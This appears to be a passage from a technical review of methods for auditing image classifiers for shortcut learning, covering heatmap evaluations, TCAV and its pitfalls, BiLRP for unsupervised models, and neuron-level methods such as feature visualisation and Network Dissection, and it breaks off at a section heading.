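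They compared heatmaps using SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Each cell below gives K-SSD, CCM and FAM in that order.

| Signal and task | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.65; 0.37; 0.51 | 0.66; 0.39; 0.55 | 0.67; 0.35; 0.53 | 0.81; 0.75; 0.68 |
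| Tag, knees | 0.51; 0.32; 0.46 | 0.49; 0.33; 0.47 | 0.47; 0.35; 0.45 | 0.76; 0.66; 0.69 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71; 0.42; 0.59 | 0.76; 0.41; 0.64 | 0.79; 0.39; 0.68 | 0.88; 0.64; 0.73 |
| Blur, hands | 0.21; 0.28; 0.48 | 0.20; 0.29; 0.49 | 0.19; 0.24; 0.47 | 0.13; 0.64; 0.51 |
| Blur, knees | 0.13; 0.23; 0.36 | 0.18; 0.22; 0.38 | 0.17; 0.27; 0.33 | 0.31; 0.67; 0.58 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29; 0.38; 0.55 | 0.30; 0.33; 0.56 | 0.31; 0.35; 0.47 | 0.35; 0.71; 0.73 |

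The heatmaps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for the stripes. The heatmaps did poorly on the blur, with K-SSD values between 0.13 and 0.35, even though the networks relied on it.

The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. For dogs, the Integrated Gradients heatmaps had a similarity to the ideal heatmap of 0.79 in the spurious networks and 0.77 in the normal ones, so someone who saw a bright tag could hardly have told which kind of network they had. The gap was wider for hands, at 0.67 against 0.46.

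The evidence on unknown shortcuts is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no reliable warning when the signal was absent. But the CCM values for every method except guided backpropagation lie between 0.22 and 0.42, which is weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. An auditor usually has only one network, though, and no normal version to compare it with. The tables also don't show how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ.

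### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user names. For the hand radiographs, the concepts were the planted signals and six regions that a radiologist would inspect. TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. A statistical test on the scores for the six anatomical regions alone found no difference between spurious and normal networks. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.

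Another method, influence functions, ranks the training images by how much they affect the network's error on a test image. When the test image contained the signal, more of the top-ranked training images did too. This worked for all three signals, but the user still had to choose a test image with the signal and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

The shortcut experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) has the same limitation. The paper's method highlights parts of the training images instead of the test image, and it increasingly highlighted a planted patch as the patch became more common in training. But the researchers had also put the patch in the test images.

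Methods that find concepts automatically might work without an auditor having to name the shortcut. One of them, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE's segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of their examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

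In a separate study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, not told | Spurious, told |
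|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants who did not know about the signals never clearly rejected the spurious classifier. The explanations made them more cautious, with a median of 3 for any of the methods and 4 without one. With influence functions, however, they were just as cautious about the normal classifier. Among participants who knew about the signals, only those using TCAV rejected the spurious classifier. TCAV may have been easier to use because it gives a score for a named concept, while users of a heatmap have to decide what the bright area means.

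Discovering a shortcut is therefore a different task from confirming one. An auditor who already suspects a visible tag can choose images that contain it, or test it as a concept, and then edit the images to rule out a false alarm. Without a suspicion to start from, the auditor has to choose the right images and recognise the problem without help. The methods did much worse in that situation, and most of them did poorly on the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

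### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even when people can't see it. They used dSprites and 3dshapes, two datasets of computer-generated shapes, and planted one of three shortcuts in the images: a small square, a stripe, or noise across the whole image. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind of network an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where 0.5 is chance.

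Integrated Gradients heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on dSprites and between 0.99 and 1.00 on 3dshapes. Across both datasets, training-example rankings scored between 0.68 and 0.89, and a concept-based method scored between 0.57 and 0.74. The heatmaps scored above chance even for images that had no signal and belonged to a class without the shortcut. Their scores for these images were at least 0.98 on 3dshapes, although the heatmaps contained nothing a person would obviously recognise as a warning.

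This shows that the information exists, but it doesn't give an auditor a way to discover a new shortcut. The second classifier learned from 70 networks that all had the same planted shortcut. An auditor with one finished model would have to guess what the shortcut might be before building such a training set.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In a simple test, heatmaps of pure noise scored a K-SSD of 0.965, compared with 1 for perfect heatmaps. The same similarity value can therefore mean different things on different kinds of image. Comparing values within one task, such as 0.79 against 0.77 for the dogs, is safer than judging a single value by a rule of thumb.

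### Does clustering solve the problem?

SpRAy can cluster the explanations for every image in a dataset, so an auditor doesn't need to know in advance which images contain the shortcut. But the dataset must include enough of those images to form a cluster. If an auditor tests the pneumonia classifier only on images from a hospital that doesn't use the tag, no cluster will contain the tag.

A heatmap can point to a shortcut even when the image doesn't contain it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained on images in which one class had a marker in one corner. Its accuracy was 98.0% on marked images and 63.0% on clean ones. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers, peaked in that corner for all of the marked images and 92% of the clean ones. Plain gradient heatmaps peaked there for 96% of the marked images and 56% of the clean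 ones. A heatmap that repeatedly highlights an empty corner would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but this clue depends on the marker having a fixed position.

False alarms are a more serious problem for clustering. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it did not help predict the animal. In the third, no training image had it. The team then compared heatmaps for the same test images with and without the watermark.

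All five attribution methods gave the watermark's area much more importance when the watermark was present, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence explained over 45% of the variation in this importance, while its link to the label during training explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar pictures.

The networks' accuracy confirms that many of these highlights were misleading. Networks trained in the first condition had an AUC of 0.92 when the watermark matched the label as in training, but 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes. Those trained in the second condition had an AUC of 0.89 in both tests, so they did not use the watermark to tell the animals apart, though they might still have used it as a suppressor, to correct for its effect on the pixels underneath. Networks that had never seen a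 watermark lost some accuracy when it appeared, so highlighting it was not entirely wrong for them.

Clark and colleagues also extracted the strongest pattern shared by the heatmaps of all watermarked images, and it clearly showed the watermark under every training condition. A clustering method could therefore find a "watermark group" in a network that ignores the watermark. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings as the horse study and argue that researchers should re-examine successes like it. Their result weakens the horse heatmaps as evidence, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested the effects of removing the tag and pasting it in, and those tests don't depend on LRP.

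### Other ways to group explanations

SpRAy compares where the relevance falls, so it may put examples of the same shortcut in different groups if the shortcut moves around the image. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, group explanations by meaning instead. They cut out the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decision, have several audio-language models describe them, and use another language model to extract the concepts that recur. A person then judges whether each concept is a proper reason for the label. This makes the groups easier to interpret, provided the language models can recognise and describe the shortcut.

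*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heatmaps with maps that divide each image into regions. In the paper's experiments, the method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. Like ACE, it works well only if the regions separate the shortcut from its surroundings.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, also cluster heatmaps, but for an attribute that the auditor already suspects, such as a patient's sex. They compare the audited model with one trained to predict the attribute and another trained on data roughly balanced for that attribute. The resulting groups can show where a suspected shortcut appears and help an auditor find images with high error rates, but the method needs labels for the attribute and two extra models.

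### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many developers now train a small classifier on top of a foundation model, which has learned general-purpose representations from a large dataset. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the work as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

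There is no class score to explain in these models, so the team explained why a model represents two images as similar. The model turns an image x into a list of numbers Φ₁(x), Φ₂(x) and so on, and the similarity of two images is the sum of the products Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x′). Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP heatmap for each of these numbers in both images and combines them:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

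The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every score in one heatmap by every score in the other. The result gives a score to each pair of regions, such as the text in one radiograph and the text in another.

The team applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with captions. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 radiographs to written annotations in both images. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the negative images from one of two sources. That is about 10 of 25 images, so the percentage is uncertain. The errors fit the explanation but don't prove that the annotations caused them.

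The evidence for another shortcut is more direct. CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every truck photograph lowered a classifier's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy with the logo back to 85.0%. Researchers had already reported this shortcut in models trained with labels, so the case partly confirms earlier findings.

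Kauffmann and colleagues also found a shortcut that ordinary heatmaps would not make clear. They examined a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph with photographs of flawless products. The heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but also some of the background. The team then expressed each image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns (frequencies) and computed the relevance of each. The background relevance came mainly from very fine patterns. When they switched to image-resizing software that smooths these patterns away, the model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%.

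This suggests a way to look for shortcuts that have no clear outline. The blur in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments also removes fine patterns, so relevance scores for frequencies might reveal it better than scores for pixels. Neither team tested this, and the auditor would still have to think of looking at frequencies.

### Testing a candidate before editing images

Any of these methods can produce a long list of suspicious features, and editing images for each one takes time. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first screens its candidates on existing data. It uses examples that contain the suspicious feature but whose label differs from the one the feature usually predicts. If the model relies on the feature, it should wrongly predict that label more often in these examples than in examples without the feature. Only features that pass a statistical test for this difference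 go on to counterfactual tests.

An auditor could compare the pneumonia classifier's false-positive rates on radiographs with and without Mount Sinai's tag. A higher rate with the tag would justify a swap test, because other features of Mount Sinai's radiographs could also explain the difference.

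## What does TCAV test about a human concept?

An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag, or any other property that people can name, can look for its influence inside the network with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). TCAV revealed two of the three shortcuts that Adebayo and colleagues planted. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Their best-known example tested whether stripes influence how a network recognises zebras. TCAV gives a global explanation, a single number for one concept, one class and one layer.

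### From example images to a score

The auditor defines the concept with example images, so it need not be something the developers labelled. The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
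4. Take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images. This is the concept activation vector (CAV), written v.
5. For each image x of the class, compute how fast the class score would change if the activations moved slightly along v.
6. Report the share of images for which this rate is positive.

The rate in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

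Here a(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a raw class score. The gradient ∇h contains one number for each neuron. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of v and adding the results gives S(x). For example, if the gradient is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), S(x) is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

A few examples can be enough to test a concept. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to find that arms mattered to the class "dumbbell". They also describe relative CAVs, in which the auditor replaces the random images with examples of rival concepts. For example, a CAV for stripes against dots and meshes captures what distinguishes stripes from other textures.

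Even a meaningless set of images produces a CAV. To guard against false results, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the training 500 times with different random images and use a t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5. Other researchers compare the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, which separate one random set of images from another. Random CAVs should average 0.5, because swapping the two sets reverses the direction and turns a score of 0.3 into 0.7.

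### A hundred zebras

Suppose the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, so the TCAV score is 0.80. The auditor repeats the procedure with nine more sets of random images, and also trains ten random CAVs. The scores, in ascending order, might be:

| CAV | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes against random images | 0.76, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.80 |
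| Random against random images | 0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.32, 0.45, 0.55, 0.64, 0.70, 0.83, 0.91 | 0.50 |

A t-test that allows for the different spreads gives t = 3.5 and a p-value of about 0.007, so the result is significant. It supports the claim that, for most of these zebra images, moving this layer's activations slightly in this direction raises the zebra score.

Two of the ten random CAVs still scored above 0.80. This can happen because images of one class often have similar gradients, so an arbitrary direction may raise the class score for most of them. If only a linear output follows the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image and any CAV scores exactly 0 or 1. An auditor should therefore report the spread of the random scores as well as the p-value.

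The agreement between the ten stripe runs shows that the result does not depend much on the random images. But every run used the same concept images, so the agreement is not evidence that the CAV represents stripes. Thirty unrelated photographs, reused in every run, could also produce scores that are all above or all below 0.5.

### What the score leaves open

The score is the fraction of images with a positive derivative, so it doesn't reflect the derivative's size. If the derivative is 0.001 for every zebra image, the score is 1.0. If it is 5 for 80 of 100 zebra images and −0.1 for the other 20, the score is 0.80, although the concept has a far greater effect. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take size into account.

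Moving activations also differs from editing an image. The shifted activations may not match those of any real photograph. A derivative describes only a very small step, so removing the stripes altogether could have a different effect, as in saturated networks, where the plain gradient fails.

TCAV tests only the concepts that the auditor names. A high score for stripes reveals nothing about the grass behind the zebras, which could matter more. (The next two sections cover methods that start from the network's own components.)

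A TCAV score near 0.5 has several possible explanations. The network may not respond to the concept, the examples may be poor, or the auditor may have chosen the wrong layer. A concept also gets 0.5 if it raises the network's output for the class on half of the images and lowers it on the other half.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could partly verify. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. Accuracy on photographs without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture had a higher TCAV score than the caption. For cucumbers, both the picture's TCAV score and the accuracy without captions rose with the proportion of wrong captions. Fifty people who saw heatmaps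 from two of the networks correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that TCAV can compare two known and clearly distinct concepts. The problems below mostly arise when concepts overlap or when the examples represent them badly.

### TCAV and linear probes

The classifier in step 3 is a linear probe, so its accuracy shows only how well a linear formula can read out the concept. Kim and colleagues found that probes recognised colours well at every layer, while their accuracy for objects increased in later layers.

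The derivative partly connects the concept to the output. In the earlier pneumonia example, the score is the sum of the activations d + t and d − t, so it does not depend on the tag t. The CAV for the tag points along (1, −1), and the gradient of the output is (1, 1). Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, which correctly shows that the output does not respond to the tag.

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier's accuracy as a test of whether a network encodes a concept, and the derivative as a test of whether it uses the concept. "Use" has a narrower meaning here than in the first section. The derivative shows how the output would change if the activations moved along the CAV, but not whether adding a tag to a real radiograph moves them in that direction.

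### Different layers can give opposite answers

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show in *Explaining Explainability* that CAVs for the same concept in two layers generally can't have the same effect on a network. Suppose a step along the earlier layer's CAV adds 1 to a neuron's value just before a ReLU. If the value was 3, the ReLU's output rises by 1, but if it was −3, the output stays at 0. No fixed step in the later layer can match both cases.

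Nicolson and colleagues proved that a CAV can match a direction in a later layer exactly for every input only if the computation between the two layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats each time the CAV is added. They consider this unlikely in a trained network. They also searched a ResNet-50, a common image network, for a later-layer direction to match its CAV for stripes, and even the best one they found did not match exactly.

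They then tested networks trained on Elements, a dataset of artificial shapes they designed so that they would know what defines each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no effect in earlier ones.

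To see how common this is, the team calculated

consistency = |2 × (share of layers scoring above the random CAVs − 0.5)|

This score is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50. However, 23% of the concept and class pairs in Elements, and 14% in the ResNet-50, scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that the effect in one layer has the opposite direction from the other three.

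Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. For an audit, it would also help to choose the layers in advance and report the results for all of them, because someone who tries many layers can often find one that gives the result they want.

### Entangled concepts

A CAV may represent more than its label suggests. Nicolson and colleagues trained two networks to recognise striped triangles. Colour and shape were independent in the first network's training data, while every red shape was a triangle in the second's. Only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers of the first network, but in the second, "red" did too.

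The team considers the score for red misleading because the second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among its 5,000 test images. This shows that the network did not need red, but red could still have helped, because every red shape in its training data was a triangle and using red as a sign of a triangle would have caused no errors. Striped red squares would be a better test. The TCAV score alone cannot separate the effect of red from that of triangles.

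The proposed check compares the CAVs of related concepts by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity between red and triangle was slightly positive in the second network. In a third, trained on data in which red and triangles always occurred together, it was almost as high as a concept's similarity with itself. The CAVs of colours that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a CAV for red also partly represents "not blue" and "not green".

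If the pneumonia classifier's CAV for Mount Sinai's tag resembled its CAV for images from portable scanners, a high TCAV score could come from either concept. Even if the similarity is low, the tag's CAV may be entangled with another concept that nobody has compared it with.

### Concepts tied to a location

In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the image, and a CAV has a list of numbers for each position in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues treat each list as a vector, calculate its length, which they call the spatial norm, and map the norms across the grid. Positions with norms near zero contribute almost nothing to the TCAV score.

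When the example images showed stripes only on the right, the map was strong on the right and weak elsewhere. The CAV therefore represents "stripes on the right". Similarly, if the tag is at the top left of every example radiograph, the tag's CAV may miss the effect of a tag at the bottom.

An auditor can vary the concept's position in the examples, or fix it to test whether position matters to the network. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while CAVs for stripes on the right often scored no better than random CAVs. The scores correctly showed that the network responded differently to the two positions.

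### An accurate classifier can have a misleading direction

The classifier in step 3 learns to separate two sets of images, and the direction that best separates them may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. The cause is the same as for the suppressor variables that Haufe and colleagues describe.

Suppose stripes raise the activation of only the first of two neurons. Both activations also contain equal amounts of background noise, with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second activation from the first to remove some of the noise, so its CAV points along (1, −0.8). The true concept direction is (1, 0). If the zebra score depends only on the second neuron, its gradient is (0, 1). Stripes have no effect on the score, but the CAV gives a derivative of −0.8 for every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and an auditor would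 conclude that stripes lower the zebra score.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, obtained the same kind of error in a similar two-dimensional experiment. Their model was insensitive to the concept by design, but the result from the usual CAV changed as they rotated the noise. They propose a pattern-CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is simply

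v = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it

In the example above, this gives (1, 0) on average, because the noise has the same mean in both sets.

The team also compared the two kinds of CAV in image networks. They took pairs of images with and without a concept and used the difference in activations as the true direction. The pattern-CAV was closer to this direction in every convolutional layer of one network (VGG16) on three datasets. The usual CAV was more accurate at classifying which images contained the concept, so a probe's high accuracy does not show that its direction is correct.

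Another test used artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part, such as the wings, so an accurate network had to use that part. Pattern-CAVs gave TCAV scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. The usual CAVs did so in only one. In one of the other two, the score fell short because noise made the influence of the wings look negative.

The difference of means does not disentangle correlated concepts. If the radiographs with the tag also have higher contrast on average, the pattern-CAV includes the contrast. Pahde and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and still suggest the usual CAV for detecting whether a concept is present.

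### Scores that change with the random images

A different choice of random images gives a different CAV and possibly a different score. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The paper's experiments on images, text, tables and models that combine images with text were consistent with this result.

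The TCAV score often did not stabilize in the same way, and the pneumonia example shows why. The true derivative for the tag is zero, but an estimated CAV of (1, −0.99) gives a derivative of 0.01 for every image and a score of 1. A slightly different sample might give a CAV of (1, −1.01), a derivative of −0.01 and a score of 0. More random images bring both CAVs closer to (1, −1), but the score still jumps between 0 and 1. In real networks, only some images have derivatives this close to zero, and those images keep the score from stabilizing.

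Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random images into several sets, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of CAVs. Someone who needs the direction itself, for example to remove a shortcut from a network, should train a single CAV on as many random images as possible.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the advice to split the images. They train one CAV on all the examples and replace each image's vote of 0 or 1 with a gradual one:

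vote = Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by the sampling of examples. A derivative of zero counts as 0.5, a derivative half a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.69, and one three standard deviations above counts as 0.999. Under the paper's assumptions, which include normally distributed noise, the vote is the probability that the true derivative is positive.

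A flatter version divides S(x)/τ(x) by √(s − 1). It has the same expected value as averaging s separate runs and, under the same assumptions, no larger variance. For a single image, the variance is roughly a third lower. This is consistent with the finding that averaging beats one ordinary run, since Wenkmann and Garreau did not consider gradual votes. An auditor could use either averaging or the gradual vote, but the gradual vote needs a good estimate of τ(x).

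Even with gradual votes, a very small derivative still eventually counts as a full vote, because τ(x) shrinks as the number of examples grows.

### Plausible scores from poor CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a melanoma detection network with an AUC of 0.91. They used 70 images for each concept. The medical concepts included regular and irregular vascular structures, and the possible shortcuts were rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

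The classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negative set was random images, where 50% is chance. The team then used images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But CAVs with opposite meanings often resembled each other most. For example, the CAV for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity only with the CAV for irregular ones, probably because both used the same negative set and so partly represented "has vascular structures".

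Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can produce meaningful scores, but the TCAV scores showed no sign of these problems. Irregular and atypical features had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have concluded that the network reasons like a doctor.

The classifiers for the possible shortcuts were 80% to 90% accurate, but the TCAV results were still unclear. Rulers seemed to make a melanoma prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another, although the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

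### Changing the concept in the image

Bjøru and colleagues propose changing the concept in the input instead of moving activations. Their framework combines the audited model with a generator, which produces images with chosen concepts, and a causal model, which describes how the concepts affect one another. For one image x with the output ŷ, they calculate the probability of sufficiency:

P(output would be ŷ′ if z were set to z′ | x, ŷ)

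This is the probability that setting concept z to a new value would have been enough to change the output to ŷ′. Averaging it over a group of images gives a global explanation. Unlike TCAV, the method needs only query access to the audited model.

The researchers demonstrated the method on a network that classifies celebrities' faces as young or not. Adding glasses to photographs of two people changed neither classification. Giving the man grey hair made the network stop classifying him as young.

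These statements are close to the counterfactual claims an auditor wants to make, but they depend on the generator and the causal model. If the generator also adds wrinkles when it makes hair grey, the wrinkles rather than the hair may have changed the answer. In the demonstration, the researchers used a language model to determine the direction of cause and effect between concepts, within some constraints they set. If the auditor knows which concepts influence which but not exactly how, the framework can sometimes give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

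The causal model requires the auditor to specify the change. In a model of the radiographs, the hospital would influence both the tag and the image contrast. Setting "tag" would then change only the tag, while setting "hospital" would change both. Pasting in a replacement tag is simpler than training a generator, so the framework is more useful for properties that an auditor cannot cut out of an image, such as a patient's age.

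### Auditing a system that reports concepts

Some systems report concepts directly, such as a lesion in a retinal photograph. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such reports depend on the right evidence. Its method works like LIME, but the surrogate consists of many small decision trees and predicts how masking patches of the image changes each concept's score.

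The audit has five measures:

- **Attribution accuracy:** whether the important patches match the regions that experts associate with the concept.
- **Fidelity:** how well the surrogate predicts the changes in the concept's score.
- **Faithfulness:** whether masking more of the relevant evidence changes the score more.
- **Stability:** whether the explanation stays the same after someone adds a date or a logo to the image.
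- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs on the same image agree.

The team compared MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, with a vision-language model that answered questions about lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. MedSAM did better at locating the evidence, and its surrogate had the highest fidelity (R² = 0.85). The vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and on stability for some of the added marks, so a single overall score would have hidden how the two models differed.

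An R² of 0.85 means the surrogate predicts MedSAM's responses to masking well, but it doesn't measure whether MedSAM identifies lesions correctly. The audit also covers only the system that reports the concepts. If a hospital uses a separate network for the diagnosis, that network could ignore the lesions, so the auditor would have to test that network's output directly.

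## What do neuron-level methods show that a network has learned?

TCAV tests only the concepts that an auditor thinks of. Neuron-level methods instead describe the inputs that each of the network's neurons responds to, so they could reveal a neuron that responds to the hospital's tag even if nobody had suspected the tag.

### Finding the inputs that excite a neuron

Activation maximisation searches for the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. The simplest way is to run a large set of real images through the network and select the few with the highest activation. If the top 20 radiographs have only a tag in common, the neuron probably responds to the tag.

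The alternative is to synthesise an image. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the activation a(x):

x_new = x + η × ∇a(x)

Here η is a small step size. Researchers usually add penalties that favour natural-looking images, much as Fong and Vedaldi penalised rough masks, and call the result a feature visualisation.

Real examples can leave the cause unclear. If every radiograph with the tag also has high contrast, the top 20 will share both. A synthetic image can separate the two, but it may look like nothing the network will meet in use. (The next section covers a variant that selects real images by a neuron's relevance to an output instead of its activation.)

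### Feature visualisations can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations were unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. Their circuit passes on the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers when the input is a photograph, and of one that responds to doughnuts when it is a visualisation. The search for a visualisation starts from noise, which the classifier does not classify as a photograph, so it ends with a picture of a doughnut. When the team replaced the visualisations of a whole layer in this way, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

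Few developers would do this deliberately, so the team also examined an unmodified image network, Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations produced by the visualisation with those produced by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those from photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore activate the "cat" neuron through different processing in earlier layers than photographs of cats do. This test covered only the last layer's neurons in one older network, so it doesn't show how often visualisations of neurons in earlier layers mislead.

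Even a faithful picture of a neuron's maximum says little about other inputs. Suppose t measures how visible the tag is, from 0 to 1, and two neurons have these activations:

a₁(t) = t²⁰

a₂(t) = 1 − (1 − t)²⁰

Two functions of t can both be lowest at t = 0, rise steadily and be highest at t = 1, yet at t = 0.5 one is about 0.000001 and the other about 0.999999. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations cannot guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint. They recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always looking at real examples too.

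### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a measurement. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels belong to them. The method then treats each neuron as a detector and asks which concept it detects best:

1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map, a coarse grid with one activation for each part of the image.
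2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the values in all the maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) across the dataset. This is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both.
5. Give the neuron the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

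An auditor could apply the same procedure to radiographs after outlining the hospital's tag by hand. Suppose there are 200 images of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 10 million pixels in total, and the tag covers 400 pixels in each image. The tag then covers 80,000 pixels, and the neuron's marked area is about 50,000. If 10,000 pixels are in both,

IoU = 10,000 / (50,000 + 80,000 − 10,000) = 0.083

The neuron gets the label "tag", although four fifths of its marked area lies outside the tag. It would still get that label if the overlap were just over 5,000 pixels, with about 90% of the marked area outside the tag.

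The fixed threshold also limits the IoU that large concepts can reach. If the lungs fill a third of each radiograph, they cover about 3.3 million pixels in this dataset. Even if all 50,000 marked pixels lay inside the lungs, the IoU would be only 0.015, so a neuron that detected lungs perfectly would not get the label "lungs".

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the labels described the regions that most excited each neuron, using only neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that even in the network with the best results, only a small fraction of neurons passed the cut-off for any concept, and about a quarter of the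 concepts matched any neuron.

Activation maximisation and Network Dissection both support the conclusion that a neuron responds to a certain kind of input in a certain dataset. Network Dissection also measures how closely the neuron's activations match the labelled concept, so an auditor should report that score, the intersection over union (IoU), along with the label.

### Labels written by other models

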